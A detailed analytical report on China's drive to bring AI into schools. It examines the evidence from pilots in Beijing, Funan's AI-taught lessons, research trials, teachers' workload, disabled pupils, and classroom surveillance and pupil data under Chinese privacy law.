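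The method only works if the answers are Lin's own. If Lin copies five correct answers from a chatbot, the system will treat the material as mastered and set work that is too hard. Quizzes in class provide a check against copying, which is a good reason for No. 13 to combine them with homework. The weakness in judging mathematical reasoning also matters, because a pupil can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning.

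The casebook describes how Zhongguancun No. 3 Primary School, in neighbouring Haidian District, used AI before, during and after class in a unit on data and averages for 346 fourth-grade pupils. A questionnaire before class showed that 60 per cent of pupils confused the uses of bar charts and line charts, so the teacher added a comparison of the two. In class, pupils decided whom to pick for a basketball shooting team, and an AI assistant turned photos of their data into tables and suggested other ways to look at them. Afterwards, the system set homework at two levels and reported frequent errors to the teacher. The school says that the share of correct answers to the relevant questions in the unit test rose from 62 to 85 per cent.

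That rise is weak evidence that the AI system raised marks. The school compares results before and after the pilot but reports no comparison with similar classes that did not take part. It also trained its teachers, wrote new materials and doubled the share of lesson time for group discussion, any of which could have raised the marks. And the city chose the cases as models for others, so it was unlikely to include failures. The school does acknowledge that teachers submitted 87 reports of trouble with the tools and that some of the AI's explanations were too technical for children of nine or ten.

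### A handful of tablets

Pilot schools are a small minority even in Beijing, at 87 of more than 1,400 primary and secondary schools. The first 50 "benchmark" institutions for AI use, named in January 2026, were 42 schools and eight universities, according to Caixin's *Beijing Designates ‘Benchmark’ Schools to Lead AI Integration in Education* (2026). The second 50 included 45 schools, according to 李's *北京市再添50所人工智能标杆校* (2026) in Beijing Daily. The city's education commission says that AI applications reach 91 per cent of pupils, but without a definition this could include both pupils who use No. 13's agent and pupils who had a single lesson with an image generator.

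Xicheng has far more support available than most districts. Its science and technology education programme has two science museums, 130 partner institutions and a panel of 18 experts, some from Tsinghua and Peking universities, according to Beijing Youth Daily. The district wants to give every school at least one expert adviser within three years.

No. 9 Primary School in Shenyang's Hunnan District, which has a handful of shared tablets, is probably closer to an ordinary urban school. Besides the lessons on Zhuge Liang and Kitty, the school uses AI for feedback on English essays and for speaking practice with AI-generated characters. These activities need only a few devices and a willing teacher. An agent like No. 13's needs a steady record of every child's work. A school with so few tablets could build that record only by scanning paper homework or typing in results, which would take up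 teachers' time.

Equipment also varies within Shenyang. In Dadong District, Liaoshen Street No. 2 Primary School has cameras that time and analyse sprints, heart-rate monitors for physical education and a system that assesses calligraphy. More equipment does not necessarily lead to more learning, since timing sprints by camera, for example, mostly replaces using a stopwatch.

The five bodies want to expand the use of intelligent technology in rural schools and in central and western China. Paying for devices would close only part of the gap with Xicheng, because its AI agents also depend on technical partners and on teachers with the time and knowledge to correct them. Schools that use AI to make up for a shortage of teachers need this correction most.

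### How much time teachers save

iFLYTEK, a Chinese maker of speech recognition and educational software, has an assistant for teachers called Sparklight. It handles lesson planning, assessment, messages to parents and administrative tasks, and adapts to the teacher's style over time. According to Xinhua's *China pioneers AI-driven education as world seeks new schooling models* (2026), the company's co-founder Nie Xiaolin said trial data showed it saved each teacher four to seven hours a week. That would be 10 to 17.5 per cent of a forty-hour week.

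Xinhua does not give the number of teachers, the length of the trial or the method of measurement, and it mentions no independent check. Nie also said that Sparklight makes lesson preparation more than 60 per cent more efficient. This could mean that teachers prepare 1.6 times as many lessons in the same time, which would cut an hour's preparation to about 38 minutes, or that preparation time drops by 60 per cent, which would cut it to 24 minutes.

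Other figures come from sources with a similar interest in the result. iFLYTEK (2024) had already reported a saving in planning whole teaching units, based on what it called large-scale application data. A teacher in Haidian gave Beijing Daily an estimate for Zhiqi, a platform the district developed with the AI company Zhipu and an education group.

| Tool or school | Task | Before | After | Who supplied the figure |
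|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparklight, 2026 | Routine administration | Not given | 60 to 80% less | iFLYTEK's co-founder |
| Earlier iFLYTEK system, 2024 | Planning a teaching unit | 2 hours | 25 minutes | iFLYTEK |
| Zhongguancun No. 3 Primary, 2025 | Preparing one lesson | 2 to 3 hours | ½ to 1 hour | The school |
| Zhongguancun No. 3 Primary, 2025 | Marking homework and analysing results | 2 to 3 days | Under 5 minutes | The school |
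| Zhiqi, 2026 | Preparing lessons | Perhaps a week | A day | Zhu Hang, an English teacher |

The largest time saving, from days to minutes, is a misleading measure of teachers' workload. No teacher spends two or three days marking one set of homework without a break, so the first figure must be the time until results are ready, while the second is the time the machine takes. Pupils benefit from faster results, but teachers save only the hours they would have spent marking, minus the time needed to check the machine's work.

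This checking could take much longer. Classes at Zhongguancun No. 3 average 43 pupils. A teacher can read through two levels of homework fairly easily, but most could not carefully review 43 individual assignments several times a week. Fitting the exercises more closely to each pupil therefore reduces the time saved, unless teachers stop checking.

Even if the savings are real, teachers may not work shorter days. Dong at No. 35 spends the time on lesson planning, guiding individual pupils and professional development, and Zhu spends it on lesson design and tutoring. Nie described the hours as free for "higher-value instructional activities". That may well improve teaching, but the plan also promises to lighten teachers' burdens. To find out whether the tools do this, someone independent of the companies would have to compare the total working hours of teachers with and without them, preferably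 over a whole school year, because a new system takes time to learn and its novelty wears off.

### Assistance and substitution

Yu Shengquan, a professor at Beijing Normal University, warned in Xinhua's June report of a "cognitive short-circuit" if AI takes over tasks that develop children's thinking at a critical stage of growth. But Yu also considers it increasingly important for people to work with machines.

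The argument behind the warning is older than the plan. In *The Cognitive Outsourcing Trap in the Application of Artificial Intelligence in Education*, Yu and Wang (2023) argue that people cannot avoid handing some mental work to devices, because information grows much faster than the brain's ability to process it. But people need enough knowledge of their own to make sense of what a device supplies and connect it with what they already know. Pupils who lack that knowledge risk mental laziness and shallow, fragmented understanding. A tool that is harmless for an accountant can therefore harm a child who is still learning to add.

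Ma Zhanyu, a professor at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, distinguishes assistance from substitution. AI assists when it organises information or gives feedback, and becomes a substitute when pupils leave the creative or analytical work to it. The distinction is useful, but applying it depends on what the lesson should teach. Lin still does the algebra when an agent chooses the next exercise. No. 35's agent is harder to classify, because if it shows pupils exactly where their code is wrong, it gives feedback but may also take away practice in finding errors, which is a large part of programming. Pupils would still get that practice if the agent told them only that a test had failed.

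Teachers can also rely too heavily on AI. The Beijing school with the tea lesson reported that some teachers and pupils relied on AI products so much that it affected their independent thinking, a notable admission in a collection of model cases. iFLYTEK (2026) advertises that its system helps teachers prepare lessons outside their own subject. This is valuable to a short-staffed school, but teachers are least able to notice the system's mistakes in those lessons.

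School leaders respond that teachers remain in charge. Wu Chunhui, vice-principal of No. 13, calls AI an auxiliary tool that cannot replace teachers in guiding values, inspiring pupils or responding with empathy. Liu Jizhong, the principal of No. 35, expects teachers to become designers of learning and "gatekeepers of AI use". Wu's answer does not address Yu's worry about pupils' minds, because pupils can still let a chatbot do their thinking at home even if teachers are indispensable in class.

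No. 13's working method is a better answer than Wu's statement, because its agent sends exercises to the teacher first and the pupils still have to solve them. Learning companions carry more risk because they deal with pupils directly, often with no teacher present. Beijing's 2024 work plan for AI in education already listed mental inertia among the dangers to be countered through technical tests, guidelines and public oversight. Outside China, Brookings' *Is it time to measure cognitive stunting?* (2026) makes a similar argument about children who use AI widely before their own skills have formed. It describes narrow, targeted use as safe and even helpful, and calls for ways to measure the effect of AI on children's development.

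Such measurements would have to continue for some time, because a quiz the next day may show a gain that later reverses. The magazine Xinmin Weekly reported in March 2026 on research at Tsinghua University in which students with an AI study companion did better than others in the first tests after class but had fallen behind them two to three weeks later. The report was about university students, so the result may not hold for children.

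## A rural high school taught by AI and a wealthy academy

*Inside China's drive to build an AI-native generation*, by Reuters, describes two schools that use AI for different purposes. Funan County Qinqing High School, in rural Anhui province, is short of qualified teachers and uses AI to supply lessons. Beijing New Talent Academy, an expensive private boarding school, teaches pupils to build things with AI.

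| | Funan County Qinqing High School | Beijing New Talent Academy |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils | 4,000, mostly migrant workers' children | More than 2,000 |
| Setting | Rural county | 12-hectare campus; $39,000 a year |
| Main use of AI | Lessons in core subjects | Apps, robots and programming |
| Models | Qwen, ByteDance and Z.AI | Its own classroom model, with features from popular Chinese systems |
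| Reported result | University admission up from below 60% to 90%, according to the headmaster | Pupils' projects |

The academy's fee is roughly twelve times the average yearly disposable income per person in rural China (23,119 yuan in 2024). Many children of migrant workers stay in their home counties while their parents work in distant cities, partly because pupils generally have to take the gaokao in the province where their household is registered.

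### Building with AI in Beijing

The academy wrote its own "digital innovation" curriculum, which covers AI, robotics and programming. Pupils program humanoid robots to play football and attend coding workshops. Even the primary classes use a flight simulator, as a photograph in *Inside China's drive to build an AI-native generation* shows. Posters encourage "vibe coding", in which a person describes a program in ordinary language and an AI system writes the code.

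Peng Gaodi, a 13-year-old pupil, has built more than 200 apps this way, including a platform for handing in homework and a second-hand marketplace, and pitches ideas to real investors. The number of apps is weak evidence of what Peng has learned, since the posters advertise a virtual world in five minutes. Better evidence would be whether other pupils use the apps and whether Peng can fix them when they fail.

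The headmaster, Liu Wei, expects only a small minority of pupils to become AI scientists or engineers. The aim is for the others to use AI as an everyday tool for learning and creating. Peng also uses it as a tutor at home, for problems that used to mean calling a teacher. The pupils at Funan also use AI when they get stuck, but Peng can get help from a well-staffed school as well.

### How the lessons work at Funan

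Funan's headmaster, Yang Tianliang, told Reuters that pupils learn core subjects through AI-generated lessons. The school uses Alibaba's Qwen and models from ByteDance and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu) to produce text, images, videos and interactive lessons. Each pupil follows a personalised class on a tablet. When pupils struggle, an AI agent asks them questions instead of giving them the answer. Yang considers patience one of its main strengths because an agent does not get tired and "never makes a student feel stupid for asking a basic question".

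Agents of this kind usually run on an ordinary large model. The developer gives the model the correct solution and instructs it to find the first wrong step in the pupil's work without revealing the answer. Suppose a pupil has to find the average speed of a car that drives half of a 120-kilometre journey at 40 km/h and the other half at 60 km/h, and answers 50. A chatbot would normally explain that the right answer is 48. A questioning agent might ask how long each half takes. Once the pupil has worked out that the halves take an hour and a half and one hour, it could ask how far the car travelled in total and in how much time. The pupil then does the last division alone. If several questions fail, the agent needs to try something else, such as showing a worked example with different numbers or messaging a teacher.

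It is unclear how much teaching Funan's own staff still do. Somebody has to organise the small-group projects that the school has introduced to get pupils to interact more. Somebody should also check the generated lessons for mistakes, which is difficult in subjects where the school lacks a qualified teacher. A school where software presents the core subjects comes close to breaking the May 2025 rule against letting AI take over the teacher's role, unless teachers choose the material, follow each pupil's progress and step in.

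Two other schools have kept a clearer role for teachers. At Keliyuan Experimental School in Shantou, on the south coast, tablets trace a pupil's mistake in mathematics to a gap in earlier knowledge and change what the pupil sees next. Teachers can see how long pupils have studied and where they are struggling, according to People's Daily Online's *Spanish scholar explores future of learning in the age of AI* (2026).

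Beimen High School in Jingzhou, Hubei, is a county-level school like Funan's, but it uses AI in a much more conventional way. Writing in a national teachers' newspaper in November 2026, the school's Party secretary described AI that marks exams and collects and analyses pupils' errors, so that teachers can better target their lessons and tutoring. The secretary first used AI seriously for paperwork, on an application for a teaching award and the files for teachers' promotions. The secretary insists that AI cannot replace a teacher's warmth or judgement of values. The article gives no exam results.

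### From below 60 to 90 per cent

Yang credits the AI lessons with helping to raise the university admission rate from below 60 per cent to 90 per cent "in recent years". Reuters could not verify the figures. If the school's 4,000 pupils are spread evenly over three grades, a rise of 30 percentage points means about 400 more pupils going to university each year, far too many to be explained by chance. If the figures are right, either the teaching improved, the pupils or the admission system changed, or the school began to count differently.

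How good this result is depends on whether "university" includes the three-year courses at vocational colleges. Nationwide, about 80 per cent of gaokao candidates now get a place of some kind, but only about 40 per cent get one on a bachelor's course. If Yang includes vocational colleges, Funan has gone from a poor result to one slightly above average. If Yang means bachelor's courses only, 90 per cent would be an extraordinary result for a rural school. Vocational colleges in Anhui also admit some pupils in spring through a separate exam, and a school can change its rate by including or leaving out these pupils.

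The school's intake may also have changed. The zhongkao sorts pupils into senior high schools of different quality (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026, *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*), so a school with a rising reputation can attract pupils with better marks. Suppose 95 per cent of pupils with good zhongkao marks get into university, and 45 per cent of the rest. A school where 30 per cent of pupils have good marks would have an admission rate of 60 per cent. To reach 90 per cent through intake alone, it would need 90 per cent of its pupils to have good marks. A change that large is unlikely, but a smaller one could explain part of the rise.

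Other changes came at about the same time. Anhui introduced a new form of the gaokao in 2024, with a different choice of subjects. A government programme to revitalise county high schools during the 2021–2025 plan period also included digital blackboards and other "smart hardware", according to ChinaTalk's *China's AI Education Experiment*. Funan's group projects could also have helped, as could longer study hours or better teachers.

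The timing is another reason for doubt. Alibaba opened Qwen to the general public in September 2023, so the first pupils who could have used it throughout senior high school graduated in the summer of 2026. Any part of the rise that came before 2024 must have had other causes. The school's admission rates for each year, with the date each grade began the AI lessons, would show how much of the rise came before the lessons.

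A proper test would use gaokao marks, since a small gain in marks can move many pupils across an admission line. It would compare pupils' gaokao marks with their earlier zhongkao marks, both at Funan and at similar schools nearby that had no AI lessons. If Funan's admission rate rose by 30 percentage points and theirs by 20, only the 10-point difference would need an explanation specific to Funan. Yang estimates that at least 200 other Chinese schools are experimenting with similar systems. The education authorities could randomly select half of the next schools to join to start at once, have the rest start a year or two later, and compare their pupils in the meantime. This would fit the "AI social experiments" that the Ministry of Education and its partners want under measure 13.

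### Earlier trials in rural schools

Researchers have already run such lotteries in rural China with an older technology, computer-assisted learning. This software sets exercises, often as games, and marks them immediately, but it cannot hold a conversation. Strömberg and colleagues, who date the main series of trials to 2010–2014, report that the software often raised results in mathematics and language, but that the effects were strong only when the people running the programme followed the rules and monitored its use closely.

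One of these trials, *Integrating computer-assisted learning into a regular curriculum* (Mo and colleagues, 2014), covered more than 4,000 pupils in grades 3 and 5 at 72 rural schools in Shaanxi. Pupils in the schools that received the programme practised mathematics on computers in fixed weekly sessions under a teacher's supervision. Their marks rose by 0.16 standard deviations compared with the other schools, enough to move an average pupil from the middle of the class to above 56 per cent of it. This is a useful but modest gain for a cheap programme.

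*Institutions, implementation, and program effectiveness* (2020), a later paper by Mo and colleagues, found that the effect of a software programme depended on supervision. The researchers randomly assigned rural schools to have the programme run by a non-governmental organisation, to have it run by a government agency, or to go without it. Pupils learned more when the organisation ran the programme, but not when the agency did. The agency's officials were more likely to break the rules by replacing normal lessons with the software, and less likely to monitor progress directly.

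*Isolating the "Tech" from EdTech* (Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared software with pencil-and-paper exercises among more than 4,000 rural pupils to test whether the computer itself was responsible for the gains. The software programme as a whole helped, but the computer generally added little or nothing beyond what pupils gained from extra practice on paper. This makes it harder to credit tablets with Funan's results, because a school that introduces tablets may also increase practice time and monitor pupils more closely.

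These trials help show how large Funan's claimed improvement is. If marks follow a bell curve and the admission line stays the same, marks would have to rise by about one standard deviation to lift the share of pupils above the line from 60 to 90 per cent. The table shows what smaller gains would achieve. The figure for India comes from a trial in Delhi by Muralidharan and colleagues (2019), who gave middle-school pupils access to after-school centres with software that adapted to each pupil's level.

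| Gain in marks | Example | Admission rate, starting from 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.16 standard deviations | Mathematics software in Shaanxi | 66% |
| 0.37 standard deviations | Adaptive mathematics software in Delhi | 73% |
| 1.03 standard deviations | Gain needed for Funan's figure | 90% |

The AI lessons may well have helped at Funan, but they are unlikely to explain the whole rise. Three successive gains of 0.16, one for each year of senior high school, would bring the rate only to about 77 per cent. The gains could be larger, however, because a large model can do more than the old software.

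### Trials with generative AI

Newer trials support Funan's choice of agents that ask questions. Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested two AI tutors on about 1,000 high school pupils in Turkey. One would give direct answers to mathematics problems, while the other was instructed to offer hints that teachers had prepared. Both groups did better than usual during practice. In a closed-book exam right afterwards, pupils who had used the first tutor scored 17 per cent lower than those who had practised without AI, while pupils who had used the second did about as well as those without AI.

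Kestin and colleagues (2025) found that first-year physics students at Harvard learned more in less time from a specially designed AI tutor than in a class with active exercises. Strömberg and colleagues found large losses among Chinese teenagers who chose their own AI tools for homework. They attribute the better result at Harvard to a well-designed tool and highly motivated students.

Both trials lasted only a few sessions, and neither tested teaching core subjects largely by AI for years, as Funan is doing. Funan's pupils also differ from Harvard students. A teenager who is far behind may be unable to answer the agent's questions, and may guess or give up. A teacher walking around the room would notice this, which is probably why supervision mattered so much in the rural trials.

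### What the plan offers poorer and disabled pupils

*China aims to build an AI literacy system* (Zou, 2026), an article in the state-run China Daily, presents equal learning opportunities as a main purpose of the plan. Outside school, city children are already much more likely than rural children to have AI study devices, and the two groups also differ in how often they use AI and how well they understand what it can do, as 冯, 王 and 李 (2025) report in China Youth Daily. A leading AI expert told the newspaper that AI would undoubtedly increase the risk of inequality between town and country.

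The most important provision for these pupils, in measure 6, concerns intelligent technology for rural schools and the central and western regions. The Chinese Ministry of Education and the other four bodies want the technology to help pupils learn independently and make education more balanced. Neither this measure nor measure 1, which supports AI courses in rural schools, sets a minimum number of devices or trained staff. The emphasis on independent learning is also hard to reconcile with the earlier trials, in which software worked best when adults supervised it. A school without enough teachers will be tempted to leave pupils alone with the software.

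Measure 6 also covers the promotion of standard spoken and written Chinese. Many rural pupils grow up speaking a dialect, and others speak Tibetan, Uyghur, Mongolian or another minority language. Pupils need standard Chinese for the gaokao and for most jobs in the cities, so software that listens to them read aloud and corrects their pronunciation could help where few teachers speak it well. But language policy is sensitive in minority regions. In 2020, when authorities in Inner Mongolia replaced Mongolian with Chinese as the language of teaching in several subjects, parents protested and kept children at home. The plan does not provide for AI lessons in China's minority languages, although measure 15 calls for multilingual courses and models to share with other countries.

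For pupils with disabilities, the five bodies want developers to produce devices that help with monitoring, assessment and rehabilitation training. The education ministry and six other departments have since gone further in a plan for special education up to 2030. According to China Daily (2026), the plan includes AI learning companions, AI-assisted teachers, help for disabled pupils in ordinary lessons and home teaching for those with severe disabilities. Home teaching could reach children who now get very little schooling. It could also give local authorities an excuse to keep children at home when they could attend school with some help, which would defeat the aim of inclusive education in measure 6.

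## Recorded classrooms and pupil data: Yunnan and Guizhou

Xinhua reported that the AI agent at Beijing No. 13 High School uses class participation as well as homework and quizzes. Software can log homework and quizzes automatically, but tracking participation requires someone to notice who raised a hand, who answered and who fell asleep. In most schools the teacher does this and writes little of it down. Some provinces now plan to use cameras and microphones to track participation.

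### What the plan allows schools to collect

Four of the measures in the Chinese Ministry of Education's plan deal with collecting data about people in schools.

| Measure | What schools or authorities would build | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Student digital records | Adjust each pupil's studies to abilities, characteristics and interests |
| 7 | Analysis of classroom teaching behaviour | Help teachers improve |
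| 8 | Evaluation over the whole course of a pupil's learning, and across moral, intellectual, physical, aesthetic and labour education | Better educational evaluation |
| 8 | Analysis of large amounts of monitoring data | Real-time warnings of safety risks on campus |
| 12 | User profiles of pupils, from big data analysis | Choose learning resources for each pupil |

None of these passages mentions cameras or facial recognition. Measure 7 is about how teachers teach, and a microphone could supply much of what it calls for. A province that adds facial recognition to lessons goes beyond the plan's wording. It could still cite measure 8, which describes the monitoring data as "multimodal", a term that normally means a mix of images, sound and sensor readings.

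A pupil's record contains facts that anyone can check, such as that Lin, the invented pupil from the algebra example, got two equations wrong on Tuesday. A profile contains what the software concludes from such facts, for example that Lin is careless or learns best from videos. These conclusions are guesses, and a wrong one is much harder to spot than a mistake in a record. The idea of a profile also appears outside China's education ministry. The 2022 standard for smart classes from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, lists a "portrait of learning status in class" among the typical uses of AI.

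The five bodies do not say how long schools may keep a record, who may read it or how a family can have a mistake corrected. These gaps matter more because linking records would be easy. Chinese pupils keep the same national registration number when they change schools, and measure 10 calls for a data network across departments, regions and platforms. The five bodies do not say whether the digital records will be part of this network.

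### What is planned and what is running

Yunnan province plans to use AI to record and analyse lessons in 14,000 classrooms, according to Reuters in *Inside China's drive to build an AI-native generation*. If Yunnan's share of China's pupils matches its share of the population, it has about 6.6 million pupils. Assuming 40 pupils per class, the programme would cover about one classroom in twelve and some 560,000 children. If each class has 30 lessons a week and all are recorded, the programme would produce 420,000 recordings a week. People could watch only a tiny fraction of these, so officials would depend on the software's summaries.

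The source of the 14,000-classroom figure is unclear. Yunnan's education department and four other departments issued an "AI + education" action plan in August 2026. Kunming Daily's *云南全学段普及人工智能通识教育* (2026) summarises the plan's 15 main tasks, which include all-fibre campus networks and AI in learning, teaching and administration, but does not mention recording lessons. The figure may come from the plan itself or from a different provincial document.

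In Fengqing, a formerly poor county in western Yunnan, all 169 primary and junior high schools have fibre connections and every class has an interactive screen, according to *云南凤庆*, an article in China Education Daily (李, 杨 and 罗, 2026). The screens bring lessons by well-known teachers into village schools. The county also has a digital platform for managing its schools, but the article mentions no software that analyses lessons. Since the schools already have screens and fibre, adding cameras and microphones would be a fairly small step.

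Xinhua's *AI“私教”走进课堂* (2026) describes a different kind of data collection at Yunnan Changshui Experimental Middle School. More than 40 pupils in a first-year senior high class sit with headphones in front of their own devices, and the system chooses exercises based on how accurately and quickly they answer. The headmaster can follow their progress in real time on a dashboard. One shy boy told the agency that he asks the AI questions he would be too embarrassed to ask a teacher. That is a real benefit, but the system may keep a record of these questions. Xinhua does not report whether teachers or the headmaster can read them.

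Reuters reports that the authorities in neighbouring Guizhou are "integrating AI facial recognition and behavioral analysis into classrooms". The present tense suggests that work has begun, but Reuters took this from provincial planning documents and names no school that uses the system. Stan (2026), in *China wants every pupil AI-literate by 2030, a Reuters investigation finds*, repeats the claims about both provinces without adding a second source. Xinhua's *AI innovates China's education landscape* (2025) describes an iFLYTEK system already in use in 2025 at a middle school in Guiyang, the provincial capital. The English teacher Zeng Xing used it to send exercises to pupils' tablets and received the answers at once. This produces a detailed record of every pupil's work without a camera.

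### From a lesson to a score

A typical system for analysing lessons has one camera facing the pupils and another facing the teacher. In each image, the software finds the people, marks the positions of their heads and joints, and assigns each person a posture, such as head down, hand raised or standing. Another program transcribes the sound and separates the teacher's voice from the pupils'. A language model can then sort the sentences into questions, explanations, praise and instructions. The system needs to match faces to enrolment photos only if the school wants results for named pupils.

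Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou has a platform of this kind. According to Peking University's *Sun Yat-sen University’s AI-powered Classroom Teaching Evaluation Reform System*, it combines recordings of teachers and students with lesson materials and blackboard writing. Teachers and administrators receive its feedback immediately.

The scores often come from methods that human observers used long before AI. In the 1960s the American researcher Ned Flanders had observers note one of ten categories every three seconds, seven for the teacher's talk, two for the pupils' and one for silence or confusion. A 40-minute lesson gives 800 such entries. Chinese researchers also use a simpler method called S-T analysis, which records only whether the students or the teacher are active at each sampling moment. It produces two numbers:

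- Rt, the teacher's share of all samples.
- Ch, the number of switches between teacher and students, divided by the number of samples.

By the usual thresholds, a lesson with an Rt of 0.7 or more is a lecture, one with an Rt of 0.3 or less is practice, and one with a Ch of 0.4 or more is a dialogue. Everything else counts as mixed.

Suppose a system takes 80 samples of a 40-minute lesson, one every 30 seconds. The teacher is active in 55 of them, and there are 20 switches, so Rt is 0.69, Ch is 0.25 and the lesson is classified as mixed. If the system misclassifies one pupil's answer as the teacher's voice, Rt rises to 0.70 and the classification changes to lecture. A teacher can also change the label without teaching any better. Six more exchanges of "Is that clear?" and "Yes" would add 12 switches if they fell on sampling moments, which would raise Ch to 0.4 and change the classification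 to dialogue.

Even correct measurements can be misleading. For example, pupils may be silent because they are carrying out a physics experiment or because they have no idea what to do, and a human observer would see the difference at once.

### How accurate the software is

Software is best at recognising plainly visible behaviour, such as raising a hand. Computer vision papers often report accuracies above 90 per cent for such postures, usually on images similar to those the software was trained on. Results are likely to be worse in a full classroom, where pupils in front hide those behind them. Speech recognition makes more mistakes with children than with adults, and when several people talk at once. In Yunnan and Guizhou, where many pupils speak a dialect or a minority language at home, speech recognition trained mainly on standard Chinese will probably do worse still.

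Attention is harder to measure than posture because it is not directly visible. For *Attentive or Not?*, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) filmed three lessons with university students and had people rate how engaged each student looked. The ratings correlated with students' own reports of their engagement and with their scores on a test afterwards. Software that used gaze, head position and facial expression came reasonably close to the human ratings. Visible behaviour therefore gives some indication of attention, but three lessons with adults are a small basis for scoring schoolchildren, and a link that holds on average may not hold for a particular pupil.

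The evidence for reading emotions from faces is weaker. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett and colleagues, 2019), a review of the research, found that people scowl only about 30 per cent of the time when they are angry. They also scowl for other reasons, such as concentrating. A system that treats a scowl as anger would miss most angry pupils and flag some who are concentrating.

Facial recognition, which establishes who someone is, works much better, although Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka of the US standards agency NIST (2019) found that many algorithms confuse children with one another more often than they confuse adults. Recognition is easier in a classroom than in police work because each face only has to be matched against forty or fifty known ones. A teacher can call the roll in two minutes without collecting anyone's biometric data, so accuracy is probably not the main problem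 with using facial recognition to take attendance.

### The "heads-up rate" at Nanjing University

A dispute at Nanjing University in November 2026 shows what such scores look like in use. The university reportedly spent 31 million yuan on a "smart classroom system" for 113 rooms, or about 274,000 yuan a room. According to China Digital Times' *Translations* (2026), it can detect faces, track whether students have their heads up and whether the lecturer is standing or sitting, and flag "sensitive words" in discussions. A screenshot from one lecture spread online:

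| What the system counted | Result |
|---|---|
| People on the class list | 159 |
| People in the room | 95 (59.75% of the list) |
| Marked as late | 70 |
| Share with heads raised (the "heads-up rate") | 92.63% |

The heads-up rate works out as 88 of the 95 students in the room and leaves out the 64 who were absent, so a lecture that two fifths of the students skipped appears successful. Many of those present had computers open, and the camera cannot distinguish a head raised towards the lecturer from one facing a screen. The lateness figure is also odd. Unless almost three quarters of those present came late, the system had the wrong starting time or took too long to recognise people.

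The blogger Ye Kefei wrote that "looking up doesn't mean you're listening", and expected students to adapt their posture to the algorithm. Another writer accepted that attendance and teaching could be better but objected that the university had not asked students and staff for consent. Kotas (2026) reported the students' anger in *So werden an dieser chinesischen Uni Studierende überwacht*, for the Swiss news site Watson. The Russian news site Life.ru (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, reported in *Большой брат следит за зачёткой* that the university then gave up counting attention. Life.ru does not report that the university removed the cameras.

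Chinese schools had similar disputes in 2018 and 2019. After a month's trial, Hangzhou No. 11 Middle School introduced a "smart classroom behavior management system" that gave teachers a real-time attentiveness score for each pupil. The vice-principal, Zhang Guanqun, said it was meant to improve interaction between teachers and pupils, according to IAPP's *Facial-recognition technology used to monitor student engagement in Chinese school*. The system was supposed to tell reading from napping and to recognise happiness, fear, anger and confusion, according to Best Practice AI's *China's Hangzhou No. 11 Middle School monitors students through facial recognition cameras*. A year later, a primary school in Jinhua, in the same province, had pupils wear headbands that measured electrical activity in the brain and sent concentration scores to teachers and parents. The local education authority suspended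 their use after a public outcry. Also in 2019, when a university in Nanjing installed facial recognition in classrooms, an education ministry official said the ministry would restrict and manage the technology, and asked schools to collect as little student data as possible.

Public anger has been fairly effective against attention scores, at least where people could see the scores in a screenshot or video. But parents in a mountain county may never see what the system records, and children are less able than university students to object.

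### Heart rates and moods

Beijing's city government plans to use AI to monitor pupils' health, and Shanghai is introducing systems to monitor both physical and mental health, according to *Inside China's drive to build an AI-native generation*. Physical monitoring can be quite simple. At the Shenyang primary school with camera-timed sprints, heart-rate monitors show how hard pupils are exercising and raise an alarm if a reading looks dangerous, Xinhua reported. The teacher can check at once whether the child is unwell, and nobody needs to keep the data after the lesson.

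Mental health is different because the software has to infer a condition from indirect signs, and a false alarm is hard to disprove. In a hypothetical school of 1,000 pupils, 50 need help. A system that detects 80 per cent of them and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the others will find 40 pupils, miss 10 and raise 95 false alarms. Only about 30 per cent of the flagged pupils would need help. That may be acceptable if the school has enough trained counsellors to talk to all 135 in private. But if the software enters each flag in a digital record that teachers can read, it will label 95 healthy children as "at risk".

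### Privacy rules for schools

In measure 16, the five bodies call for security standards, rules on devices in schools, assessment and registration of AI products, and a review of large models' output. They mention privacy only as something to protect from leaks, although Chinese law goes further. Protection from leaks covers a hacker stealing recordings from a school, but not whether the school should make them.

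| Rule | In force since | Relevant requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Personal Information Protection Law | November 2021 | Treats biometric data, and all personal data of children under 14, as sensitive; demands a specific purpose and sufficient necessity; requires a parent's consent for under-14s |
| Regulations on the Protection of Minors in Cyberspace | January 2024 | Limit staff access to minors' data to what their work requires; require yearly audits |
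| Measures on the use of facial recognition | June 2025 | Require an impact assessment beforehand; keep face data on the device by default; require an alternative for people who refuse facial identification |

Most pupils turn 14 in grade 8, so the strictest protection covers primary school and part of junior high. Older pupils still have some protection, since face data are sensitive at any age.

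These rules would make Guizhou's facial recognition hard to justify if applied strictly, because "sufficient necessity" is a high standard for a technology that replaces a roll call. But the law also lets public bodies process data without consent when their legal duties require it, and a school could argue that those duties include teaching and keeping pupils safe. And consent means little in a classroom, because if two parents out of 45 refuse, the school has to switch off the camera, move their children or film them anyway.

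Another gap in the 2025 measures is that they define facial recognition as using a face to identify a person. Software that counts raised heads without identifying the pupils probably falls outside this definition, and so might Yunnan's recordings if they concentrate on the teacher. The general data law would still apply to any recording in which people can recognise a child. China has no equivalent of the European Union's February 2025 ban on AI that infers emotions in schools, which has exceptions for medical and safety reasons.

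The guidance that 教育部 (the Ministry of Education) gives teachers is stricter than its plans for schools. The ministry asks teachers who use generative AI to pay attention to algorithmic bias and data security, and the May 2025 guide forbids them to enter personal data into AI tools. A teacher who pasted one pupil's marks into a chatbot would break that rule, while a school system may collect far more about everyone in the class. The difference is partly reasonable, because a school can check a supplier and sign a contract with it, but pupils are just as exposed if the supplier is careless.

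### Feedback or surveillance

CSET's summary says the plan advocates "improving the effectiveness of classroom surveillance of teachers and students". That is harsher than the text of measure 7 supports, because the measure's stated aim is to help teachers develop. But it fairly describes what Guizhou is planning and what the same equipment could do anywhere.

Supporters reasonably argue that recording lessons could improve teaching. Chinese teachers regularly sit in on each other's lessons and discuss them afterwards, but a teacher alone in a village school has few colleagues to learn from. Automatic feedback can also work. In a randomised trial with 224 mathematics and science teachers in Utah, Demszky and colleagues used software to analyse sound recordings of lessons. Teachers who received feedback asked 20 per cent more questions that pressed pupils to explain their thinking. The researchers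 found no effect on other teaching practices. Some teachers never looked at the feedback, and others doubted its accuracy.

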